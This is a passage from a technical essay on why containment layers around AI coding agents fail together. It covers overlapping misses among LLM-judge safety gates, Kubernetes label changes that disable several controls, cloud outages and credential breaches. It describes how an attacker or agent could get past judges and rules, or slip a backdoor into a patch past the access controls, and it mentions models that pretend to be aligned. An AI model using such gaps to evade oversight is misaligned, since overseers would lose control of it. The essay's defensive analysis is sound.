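In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). One bad program inflated the expected number, which makes this excess look mild next to the tenfold excess in 1986. That program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures,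 where fewer than 3 were expected.

The most common mistake was again in the geometry. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger for a long, flat triangle. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this seems to put too little blame on the agents, because the specification states the circle condition clearly and they implemented a different one.

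Changing the agent or the language did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. In 121 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs they came from different agent systems.

Ron and colleagues also tried a majority vote in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they call the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But most of that gain comes from outvoting the one bad program, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. The vote never failed in 11,844 groups, but in the other 5,452 it failed about 416 times on average, roughly as often as a single program with the circle mistake. If two programs in a group make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one.

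The experiment tested only code writing, on one small program, with one attempt per combination. But it suggests that a second coding agent from another company is a weak safeguard against the first agent's misunderstandings.

### Text rules and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that are more varied and more like those used around AI agents. Each is a gate that checks actions the agent proposes, such as shell commands, and allows or blocks them. One gate is a set of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a tool Yang also developed. The other four are language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang tested all five gates on 1,119 actions with known correct answers, 560 of which should be blocked.

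Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions. They missed 29 of the same actions (5.2%), compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

Pairing Opus with the rules worked much better, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. Together, Opus and the rules missed 1.3%, or 7 actions, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. When Opus missed an action, the rules also missed it 12% of the time, close to their usual rate.

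Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each as good as the typical layer in the stack, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. The typical miss rate, g, is the geometric mean of the individual rates. Since n independent layers would together miss gⁿ of the dangerous actions,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

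Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so g is simply 0.1054. Their joint miss rate is 0.0518, which gives

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32.

Two judges are worth about one and a third layers, while the rules and Opus together are worth 2.06. The lowest possible value of this number, n, is 1 when the two layers are equally good and higher when they are not. A fairly high n can therefore simply reflect that one layer is much worse than the other. Yang reports the lowest possible value beside each result.

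The other pairs show the same pattern. Any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus any one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth fewer than two. If four classifiers like Anthropic's overlapped as much as Yang's judges, they would miss about 1 dangerous action in 20, instead of the 1 in 1,200 they would miss if they failed independently.

Using judges from different companies hardly helps. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it overlapped with the American models about as much as they overlapped with each other. Other researchers have found the same tendency outside security. Yang cites work by Kim and colleagues in which models from different companies gave the same answer to most of the questions that both got wrong. Ghanem cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors are becoming more alike as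 the models become more capable. If that continues, combining judges will help less and less, even as each judge improves.

It is unclear why the judges miss so many of the same dangerous actions. They may have learned the same blind spots from similar training data, or some actions may be hard to recognise as dangerous, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang tried to separate the two explanations but could not. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method of calculation.

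### Independence and competence

A layer can be independent of the others and still be ineffective. A gate that blocks half of all requests at random is independent of every other gate, but it only halves the joint miss rate, and it would frustrate users by blocking half of their legitimate requests. Safety depends on the joint miss rate, which reflects both how independent the layers are and how effective each one is.

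Yang's rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of two collections and 52.9% in a third, which covered cloud accounts and other subjects the rules weren't written for. One of the first two collections was the rules' tuning set, and the project team had patched the rules after finding gaps in the other. In a new setting, the rules' failures may therefore remain fairly independent of a judge's, while the rules still miss half of the dangerous actions that the judge misses.

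A safeguard's individual accuracy is also a poor guide to whether it will catch what the others miss. Yang added a pack of cloud rules that cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a request for human review as a miss. The extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. But a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, caught a few that the judges had missed. A company that chooses safeguards by their individual scores could easily spend money on the wrong one.

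Individual scores are also unstable. Yang logged which model answered each call and found that an older version of Opus had handled 50 of 112 batches, usually without notice. In a later run with fixed model versions, an older Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions, while the newer Sonnet in the main run had missed 95. The rules still overlapped little with the judges, and the judges overlapped heavily with each other.

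The results depended heavily on whether a request for human review counted as a catch or a miss. GPT-5.5 asked for review in 47 of the 560 cases. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if those requests count as catches, which made it by far the best judge, and 9.8% if they count as misses. Switching between the two counts reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that asked for review most often. The right choice depends on what the human reviewer would do, which the study did not measure. Reviewers as lenient as Anthropic's users would probably approve some of these dangerous actions.

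Yang also did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Before collecting the main set of verdicts, Yang decided to call a pair independent only if a miss by one layer changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two in either direction. No rule-and-judge pair met this standard. For GPT-5.5 and the rules, the data were consistent with a miss by one multiplying the odds of a miss by the other by anything from about a third to ten. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang discarded it because two judges whose failures clearly overlapped also passed. The 1.3% joint miss rate rests on only seven actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%.

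All three collections came from Yang's own project. On 558 risky command-line snippets from another team, every gate missed most of the cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The difference between rules and judges remained but was smaller.

The most important limit is that nobody was trying to get past the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them and also contains text meant to mislead a judge. The attacker would look for the few actions that both gates miss, and Yang warns that a score near 2 offers no protection against this.

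Alignment techniques, which aim to make a model safe through its training or design instead of limiting what it can do, can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Training on human ratings, training on another model's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision are among the easiest techniques to use today, and they share almost all of these conditions. Debate between models and direct changes to a model's internal representations overlap much less, so Dung and Mai recommend studying how to combine them. They call the comparison exploratory, and it rests on judgement. Their text and summary table are inconsistent about whether one technique,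 iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception. A shared condition shows only that two techniques could fail together, not how often they would.

### Identity, network and admission controls

Yang did not measure identity, network or admission controls. The rules and the judges all read the text of an action to assess whether it is dangerous. Other containment layers check narrower things, such as whether a token is genuine, whether a destination is on the list, or whether someone has approved an image. A disguised command may get past a judge, but a firewall that blocks the address will still block the connection. This is a reason to expect less overlap between the failures of a judge and a network policy than between those of two judges, but Yang's figures cannot be used to estimate any difference.

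Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests that such controls might still fail together on harmful actions that stay within the access the agent already has. Suppose the coding agent hides a back door in a bug fix. Its token is genuine, its role lets it submit patches, the code host is on the proxy's list, and no new container starts. The identity, permission, network and admission layers would all let the patch through every time, because none of them examines what the patch does, so θ is 1 for this action. If 1 dangerous action in 1,000 is of this kind, the joint miss rate is at least 1 in 1,000, however well the four layers work and however separately the company runs them. A judge that reads the patch or a human reviewer could catch some of these actions, so either would add more here than a fifth control on access.

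Yang's measurements also leave out the shared causes from the earlier calculations, such as a bad change that disables two gates at once or a thief with the credentials to rewrite them. Every gate was working when it judged an action. A bad change that opened both gates for 1 dangerous action in 10,000 would add little to the 1.3% that the rules and Opus already miss together, but it would matter far more for the better layers in the earlier examples.

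## How can one configuration change disable several layers?

Many containment rules use shared labels to identify the programs they apply to, so changing a label can switch off several protections without altering the rules themselves. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, which are named groups of pods, accounts and rules. Administrators attach key-value labels such as "tier: sandbox" to a namespace. A rule can then include a selector, a condition like "every namespace labelled sandbox", to define where it applies.

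### Following one label change through the cluster

Suppose the company runs its coding agent in a namespace with two labels. The company invented one, "tier: sandbox". The other is built into Kubernetes and sets the pod rule to "restricted", the strictest of three levels. While tidying the repository, an engineer replaces both labels with those of a namespace for trusted internal tools, "tier: internal" and the loosest level, "privileged". A colleague approves the two-line change, and the deployment program applies it.

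The image check stops at once. The company runs it as an admission webhook, a call from the API server to a separate service, with a selector that covers namespaces labelled "tier: sandbox". According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the selector determines whether the API server calls the webhook. After the merge, the API server no longer calls it, so any image can start.

Configuring the webhook to fail closed, which is the default, doesn't help because that setting applies only when a call fails, and here the API server never makes the call.

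A webhook that checks changes to the namespaces themselves could miss the edit too. When a request changes a namespace, Kubernetes compares the webhook's selector with the new labels in that request, so a webhook that covers only sandbox namespaces isn't called when a request removes the sandbox label. A selector that covers every namespace except a few exempt ones is safer because it still matches if somebody deletes the label. It would fail, though, if somebody pasted in an exempt value, as happened here.

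The pod rule loosens as well, because Kubernetes reads the rule's level from the namespace's label. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* explains that the rule applies when a pod is created, so the agent's current pod is unaffected, but the next one can be privileged. Kubernetes also tests existing pods whenever someone changes this label and returns any violations as warnings. But pods that met the strict level also meet the loose one, so the engineer sees no warning.

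Relabelling the namespace affects the network layer less. A built-in network policy belongs to one namespace and selects pods inside it, so the agent's default-deny egress policy stays in force. According to Kubernetes, namespace labels only affect which pods a policy accepts at the other end of a connection. If an internal database's policy accepts connections from any namespace labelled "tier: internal", giving the agent's namespace that label means the policy will allow the agent's connections too. The agent still can't connect, because both ends have to allow a connection and its egress policy allows only name lookups and the proxy.

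That barrier depends on how the company wrote its egress rule. Some network plugins, such as Calico, offer policies that cover the whole cluster and can select namespaces by label. A default-deny rule that selects the agent's namespace this way would stop applying to the agent as soon as the label changed.

The looser pod rule can also undermine the network layer. The "privileged" level admits pods that share the network address of the machine they run on. Kubernetes does not define how network policies affect such pods, and according to its documentation, most network plugins ignore these pods when matching pods to policies. If the agent's role lets it start pods for test runs, such a pod could probably reach whatever the machine can reach. The two admission rules would then have failed from a common cause, and the network layer would have failed in a cascade from the looser pod rule. The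 agent's token and role would not change.

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists permission to edit a namespace among the ways to gain extra privileges. It warns that a user with this permission may be able to loosen pod security or set labels that "indirectly allow access" to services. Kubernetes provides a partial remedy for selectors by giving every namespace an unchangeable label that contains its name. A webhook that selected the agent's namespace by that label would still have applied to it after the merge.

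Nothing in this sequence produces an error message, and reading the cluster's configuration afterwards may not reveal the problem. Kubernetes stores a network policy even if no plugin enforces it, so an administrator who looks up the egress policy will find it whether or not it works. The Kubernetes interface doesn't show when a plugin has put a new policy into effect, and network policies have no option to log the connections they block.

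### Copied faults

Teams usually start their configuration from a template, a published module, or the defaults, so any fault in the original spreads to every copy. Engineers call this correlated misconfiguration. For example, a troubleshooting guide might include a network policy that allows all outbound traffic. Kubernetes combines the permissions from every policy that applies to a pod, and no policy can explicitly deny a connection. Wherever a team pastes in this policy and forgets to remove it, the default-deny policy beside it no longer blocks outbound traffic.

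Insecure configuration is common. In *The Seven Sins* (2019), Akond Rahman, Chris Parnin and Laurie Williams scanned 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories for Puppet, a tool that sets up servers automatically. They found 21,201 instances of seven kinds of weakness, including hard-coded passwords and administrator rights given by default. One hard-coded secret had lasted 98 months. A 2023 study by Rahman and other colleagues found 1,051 misconfigurations in 2,039 Kubernetes files. But neither total separates independent mistakes from copies of the same mistake, so these studies can't show how strongly such faults are correlated.

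A power failure at a Google data centre in Britain is an example of a copied fault. The site had two controllers for its emergency generators, one active and one on standby. On 20 October 2026, one of the site's two main power feeds was disconnected for repairs when a cable fault cut off the other. The voltage sensors on the disconnected feed were on the supply side of the open switch, where the cable was still live. Both controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so both treated the site as powered and neither started the generators. The batteries ran out after about seven minutes, and the disruption lasted more than six hours, according to Google Cloud. Google then planned to check the controllers at similar sites for the same fault.

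### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a single policy record disrupted Google's cloud services worldwide. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted on a status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to a program called Service Control. The program checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own data store, which should keep a failure in one region from affecting the others.

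On 29 May, Google added a new quota check and released it region by region. The new code would run only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the release, so the gradual rollout never tested it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Google copies quota policies worldwide within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted in every region.

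Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the faulty check everywhere within 40. Some of the larger regions took longer to recover, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in Iowa, because the restarting copies overloaded their shared database. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), which reposts Google's preliminary findings, puts the outage at three hours in total. BTW Media reports more than seven hours and over 50 affected services. The longer figure probably includes products that recovered after Service Control did. The outage also took down Google's system for reporting outages, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour.

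### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare filters and delivers traffic for many websites. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database to make access control more precise. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, this made some underlying tables visible to a query that lists the traits, or features, used to detect bots. The query didn't specify a database, so it began to return duplicates. The file built from the results doubled in size, and Cloudflare's systems automatically sent it to every machine on the network.

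The traffic software had room for 200 features. Cloudflare normally used about 60, but the bad file exceeded the limit and crashed the software. Errors began at 11:20 according to the main text of Cloudflare's report, or 11:28 according to its timeline. At first the database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This led engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06.

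The same file affected different parts of Cloudflare in different ways:

| Part of Cloudflare | What went wrong | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|
| New traffic engine | It crashed | Error pages |
| Old traffic engine | It gave every request a bot score of zero | Sites that block bots turned away real visitors |
| Access, which handles logins to private applications | Most new logins failed | Error pages, though existing sessions continued |
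| Email Security | It lost a source of data on senders' reputations | Less accurate spam detection |

The old traffic engine's failure is the most worrying for containment, because the software returned wrong scores in the usual format and reported no error. The scores were low, which marks a visitor as a probable bot, so the engine blocked people. If low scores had marked probable humans, the same fault would have let every bot through.

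A second Cloudflare outage followed on 5 December. Engineers were strengthening protection against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular web framework, and turned off an internal testing tool that got in the way. They used an emergency switch that had worked many times before but had never been used on this type of rule. The switch exposed a bug that had been in the old traffic engine for years. Sites carrying about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for roughly 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). The new engine, written in another language, did not have the bug, so having two engines limited the damage. In the November outage, both engines had failed on the same file.

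All three outages began when software received a data file or setting it couldn't handle. The same thing happened in 2024, when a CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company released new software in careful stages but sent out configuration changes within seconds. Google had done much the same, releasing the code gradually and the policy instantly.

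### What these outages can teach about containment

The outages are good evidence that a shared configuration system can spread one fault across boundaries meant to contain it. Google's regions had separate programs and data stores, but this did not help once every data store held the same bad record. Containment layers that take their rules from one repository are exposed to the same kind of failure.

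Published outage reports are poor evidence of how often layers fail open. Almost all of the failures in these reports blocked requests, which people notice quickly. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, and an automated test at Cloudflare detected the problem three minutes after the first errors in its timeline. A missing egress policy causes no errors and might even make the agent's work go more smoothly. Outage reports would therefore consist mostly of failures that block requests, even if failures that let requests through were just as common. The reports also don't give the number of harmless configuration changes, which is needed to calculate a failure rate, and they describe faults that nobody was trying to exploit.

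Blocking everything is the safe way for containment to fail, but it can disrupt work. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud reported that customers using Gemini through its platform saw more errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. A company whose agents all depend on one filter would have the same problem, and its managers would probably ask whether the agents could keep working without the filter next time.

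Both Google and Cloudflare responded to their outages by making some checks fail open. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes such decisions as trading one risk for another, since Cloudflare had caused both of its outages while trying to improve security. Letting traffic through without a bot score is sensible for a company that delivers websites, because a few extra bots do less harm than an outage, but the same choice would be wrong for the proxy around a coding agent. Google's plan is harder to judge because Google promises that Service Control will still serve requests if a check fails, but doesn't distinguish quota checks, where this is fairly harmless, from authorisation checks, where it could be dangerous.

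By May 2026, Cloudflare had adopted a better first step of keeping the last configuration that worked. If none is available, bot detection fails open, while other products fail open or closed depending on which does less harm. Keeping the old rules usually suits containment too, since an outdated egress policy is much better than none. But if an update was meant to withdraw access, the old rules would leave that access in place. This approach also wouldn't have caught the label change, because that configuration was valid.

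Kubernetes (2022) suggests a compromise for clusters with several webhooks, in which critical controls fail closed and less critical ones fail open. Some webhooks edit requests, for example by adding a missing security setting. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* also recommends letting these fail open, with a later check to reject anything that doesn't comply. This works only if the later check is still running. But the guide also recommends combining small webhooks on one server and using namespace labels to limit where each applies. A team that followed all this advice could end up with an editing webhook and its backup check on the same server, both applying to namespaces with the same label. If the backup also failed open, a crash of that server would disable both.

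A failure that blocks requests can also lead engineers to bypass the layers by hand. During the November outage, Cloudflare's engineers restored logins by routing some services around the failed software. They had also struggled to reach their own tools because the company's security systems kept them out, and Cloudflare later built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. Emergency access like this is often necessary, but an engineer under pressure during an outage may turn off several of an agent's containment controls at once.

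### The case for a single source of configuration

Many engineers would argue that keeping all the rules in one reviewed repository prevents more failures than it causes. Without one, live systems drift from their intended settings as people make urgent fixes and forget to record or reverse them. The repository gives every change an author, a reviewer and a history, and lets the deployment program undo unrecorded edits. It also makes regular checks easier, such as the reviews of webhook settings that Kubernetes recommends doing by hand or with an automatic scanner.

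In the label example, splitting the repository would make the dependence on the label harder to see without removing it. Suppose one team keeps the namespaces in its own repository, another keeps the admission rules in a second, and the first team renames "sandbox" to "agent-sandbox". The image check would stop applying, just as it did after the mistaken merge. In a single repository, an automatic test could compare every selector with every label and reject a change that leaves the agent's namespace uncovered.

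Cloudflare has collected its engineering rules in one place, and AI reviewers now check all of its code against them. Cloudflare writes that with these rules in force, both of its outages "would have been rejected merge requests instead of global incidents." This is plausible, since both involved a known kind of programming error, but Cloudflare wrote the rules after it knew what had gone wrong. Review is weaker when a change looks harmless and the fault is somewhere else. The changes that set off the outages, a more precise database permission and the removal of an unneeded testing tool, were both reasonable. To catch the fault in the label change, the colleague who approved it would have had to know which selectors relied on the old labels.

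Whether a shared template is safer than separate configurations depends partly on whether one mistake is enough to cause harm. Suppose a company has 20 clusters and each configuration has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake. If 20 teams write their configurations independently, the chance that at least one contains a serious mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all 20 clusters use the same template, the chance is 5%, but a mistake affects every cluster. The template is therefore safer against an intruder who needs only one weak cluster.

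The calculation favours separate maintenance for layers around a single agent, because all of them have to fail before the agent gets out. Suppose four separately maintained layers each have a 5% chance of being wrong at any given time. If their mistakes are independent, all four are wrong together with probability 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Suppose instead that a single repository with careful review cuts the chance for each layer to 0.5%, but 1% of the remaining mistakes affect all four layers. The probability that all four are wrong together is then 0.005 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000, which is eight times as high even though each layer is wrong a tenth as often.

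The result reverses if the separate layers are badly maintained. If drift leaves each of them wrong 20% of the time, all four are wrong together 1 time in 625, which is 32 times as often as with the shared repository. With these invented figures, the two arrangements fail equally often when each separate layer is wrong about 8% of the time. A small team that struggles to keep four sets of rules up to date is therefore probably safer with one. A company with a competent network team could gain a lot by having that team manage the egress rules separately.

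This comparison covers only honest mistakes, since reviewing changes to the repository doesn't stop someone who has stolen the deployment account's credentials.

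## How can one credential or identity system open several layers?

Someone who steals the deployment account's credentials doesn't have to find a flaw in any layer. The API server accepts the stolen token because it is genuine, and the other controls then treat the thief as the deployment program.

Identity is probably the most common dependency that containment layers share, because most of them rely on a name supplied by the identity system. Roles give rights to named accounts. Many proxies and gateways check a token before they forward a request, and admission rules can exempt named users. The audit log, where a company would look for an intruder, records whatever name was on the token. Even a network policy, which filters traffic by address and never reads a token, depends on identity to control who may change its rules, and any account with the right role can delete it.

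In the running example, a thief who used the deployment account could delete rules, create new accounts, issue tokens for existing ones and give the agent's own account administrator rights. New accounts would keep working after the company replaced the stolen credentials. The deployment program undoes edits to the resources it manages, but it would probably ignore an account that was never in the repository. In the audit log, all these changes would appear under the name of a program that changes the cluster many times a day. The thief couldn't switch off the log with an ordinary request to the API server, because the log's settings are in files on the server's machine.

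Three large breaches, and one flaw that a researcher reported before any known attack, show how much access such credentials can give and which controls still work against them.

### Capital One, 2019

The US bank Capital One kept credit card applications in rented cloud storage. A firewall filtered requests to its servers, cloud roles limited which accounts could read which folders, and the bank also used encryption and kept logs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), a mistake in the firewall's configuration let an outsider run commands on a server. One command obtained the credentials for the firewall's cloud role. The intruder used that role to list more than 700 storage folders and copy data from some of them.

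A network control, the firewall, had supplied the permission to read the data. The storage service worked correctly, since it received genuine credentials for a role that was allowed to read those folders. A firewall has no obvious need to list a bank's storage, and Capital One told investigators that the role did not ordinarily do so. If the role had been narrower, the same mistake would probably have exposed a server but not the credit card applications.

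Capital One said at the time that the intruder's access also decrypted the data, so encryption failed along with the permissions. Tokenisation, which replaces a sensitive number with a meaningless substitute, held up better. Capital One protected the real numbers with different keys. The intruder took data on about 100 million applicants but only about 144,700 US Social Security numbers, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. About 1 million Canadian social insurance numbers were also exposed, so the protection was far from complete.

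Capital One's logs recorded the copying on 22 March 2019, but the bank learned of it on 17 July, when a stranger emailed that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub. The OCC (2020), which regulates national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. The OCC also found that the bank lacked an effective alert system, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

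The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that the Capital One intruder scanned the cloud provider's customers for similar firewall mistakes and stole data from more than 30 organisations. A jury convicted the intruder, a former employee of the provider, in 2022.

### Storm-0558, 2023

Many identity systems sign each token with a private key. Other services check the signature but usually don't confirm with the identity system that it issued the token. Anyone who steals the key can therefore make a valid token for any user the key covers. Passwords and second factors don't prevent this, because services treat the token as proof that the user has already logged in.

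In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a group that investigators linked to China, used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

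Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and organisations, each with its own keys. This separation should have prevented most of the damage, because the stolen key was for consumers. But customers had asked for one place to look up valid keys, so Microsoft listed both kinds together. It did not adequately update the software that checked tokens, and the email service for organisations began to accept consumer keys. The board concluded that the stolen key and this flaw together gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Customers could not have kept the intruders out with stricter mailbox permissions, because the forged tokens named people who were entitled to read the mail.

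Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, so it should not have been in use. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped entirely after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. Nothing alerted them to the age of the remaining keys.

The State Department detected the intrusion using a rule it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that checked a log for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence, and the board found that few if any other victims had that licence. The alerts could have passed for normal activity, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that someone was forging tokens.

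This log was useful because it recorded what each application did in a mailbox, even if the application's token looked genuine. When US government investigators later reproduced the email theft, they concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Cancelling the key was also effective. Storm-0558 turned to phishing almost immediately, and any further attempt to use the key identified the intruders.

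Nobody knows how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and had to correct a public statement that named a probable cause. Not knowing the cause makes it hard to estimate how likely another theft is or to be sure that the weakness is gone.

### Actor tokens, 2025

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. As he explained in *One Token to rule them all* (2025), Microsoft's services used internal "actor tokens" to act for a user when they contacted each other. An old interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which organisation they came from. With a token from a test organisation, he could have acted as any user, including a top administrator, in almost any other organisation on the service.

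Such an administrator can reach an organisation's email and files and take control of its Azure cloud resources. Many organisations restrict logins with Conditional Access, rules that can require, for example, an approved device or location. Actor tokens bypassed those rules, so no customer setting could have stopped an attack. Nobody could cancel a token during the 24 hours it lasted. Issuing one left no log entry, and neither did reading data through the old interface. Changes usually left an entry, but under the name of the administrator the attacker was impersonating.

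MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days after Mollema reported it, and found no sign of abuse in its internal records. That finding would be more reassuring if the system had full logs. Microsoft told customers in a public notice that they didn't need to do anything. That was correct, since the fault was on Microsoft's side, but SecurityWeek argues that the notice disguised a far greater threat.

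Separate keys would probably have limited the damage. The isolated clouds Microsoft runs for some governments sign tokens with their own keys. Mollema thinks an attack from the public cloud would probably have failed there, but had no access to one to test this.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Many of these connections used OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password. Drift held the tokens for every customer connected this way.

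According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used these tokens between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. Tokens for another Drift feature gave access to a very small number of Google email accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

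Any program that held as many customers' tokens as Drift did would have been just as useful to the thief. Salesforce's own platform had no flaw, and Drift's language model played no part in the theft.

The tokens also led to other credentials. Larsen and colleagues found that the thief searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys. The thief exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers can paste credentials into these cases when they ask for help, and Cloudflare (2025) later found 104 of its API tokens in the text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity. None of its own services or infrastructure was compromised.

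The thief also tried a stolen token against the identity company Okta, and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that Okta had set up Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, so Salesforce rejected the token even though it was genuine. Many companies don't use this control because it takes a lot of manual work and every supplier has to cooperate, according to CyberScoop. The effort seems worthwhile for services that hold important data. Two months later, intruders stole tokens from another Salesforce add-on, Gainsight, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta again escaped harm.

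Another barrier worked inside Salesloft. Its main product ran separately from Drift, and the security company Mandiant found evidence of only limited reconnaissance there.

### Credentials that outrank the layers

These cases have a common pattern. The controls that failed accepted the credential as sufficient proof, while those that worked depended on something else:

| Case | Credential | Controls it got past | What worked or probably would have |
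|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | A firewall's cloud role | Storage permissions, encryption | Tokenisation with different keys |
| Storm-0558 | A signing key | Login checks, mailbox permissions | A log of mailbox activity |
| Actor tokens | An internal service token | Login rules, permissions, most logging | Separate signing keys for government clouds |
| Salesloft Drift | Customers' OAuth tokens | Login checks, Salesforce permissions | A list of approved addresses |

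How much a credential opens depends on its rank. The example agent's token allows only what the agent's role allows. An administrator's token lets its holder change every layer the administrator manages. Whoever holds the key that signs the cluster's tokens can make a token for any service account, including the deployment account. They can also assume cloud roles, since the cloud provider accepts tokens signed by the cluster. Making tokens short-lived reduces the harm if one is stolen, but the holder of a signing key can make new ones.

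Once someone steals a credential that can reconfigure every layer, all of the layers are certain to fail. Adding another layer under the same account doesn't help, because the thief can reconfigure that one too.

Separate administrator accounts help, up to a point. Suppose that each account has a chance p of theft in a year, and that a thief needs k accounts to open all the layers. One identity system issues all the accounts, and it has a chance q of being compromised. If these events are independent, the chance that a thief can open everything is

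P = q + (1 − q)pᵏ.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 1 in 990 with one account and about 1 in 91,000 with two. A third account reduces it only to about 1 in 100,000, because the shared identity system then accounts for nearly all of the risk. These figures are invented, and they understate the risk if one engineer keeps both accounts' credentials on the same laptop.

Still, there is a good case for a shared identity system, because it lets defenders cut off access everywhere at once. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days before Cloudflare heard about the breach. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to cancel those keys themselves. Okta concludes that companies should connect all their applications through a "unified identity security fabric". Okta sells such products,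 and following its advice would make one system even more valuable to attack. In 2023, intruders stole customers' session tokens from Okta's own support system.

The benefit of central control depends largely on how soon someone notices a theft. Drift's tokens stopped working 12 days after the thief first used them, three days too late to protect Cloudflare.

### Shared and inherited credentials for AI agents

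Developers often give an agent either a single service account that it uses for everyone or the login of whoever started it. Both are convenient, but either can give the agent more authority than its task needs.

An agent that acts through its own shared account can do anything that account permits, regardless of who is asking. If it inherits the user's login instead, it can do anything the user may do, regardless of the task. A safer rule allows only actions that both the agent's account and the user are permitted to take.

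In the running example, the agent's cloud role lets it read a test database and write to one storage folder. Suppose an intern can only read the test database, while a senior engineer can read both the test and production databases and merge changes to the repository.

| Access rule | Agent working for the intern | Agent working for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account (A) | Reads test data, writes to the folder | Reads test data, writes to the folder |
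| Inherited login (U) | Reads test data | Reads test and production data, merges changes |
| Both must allow it (A ∩ U) | Reads test data | Reads test data |

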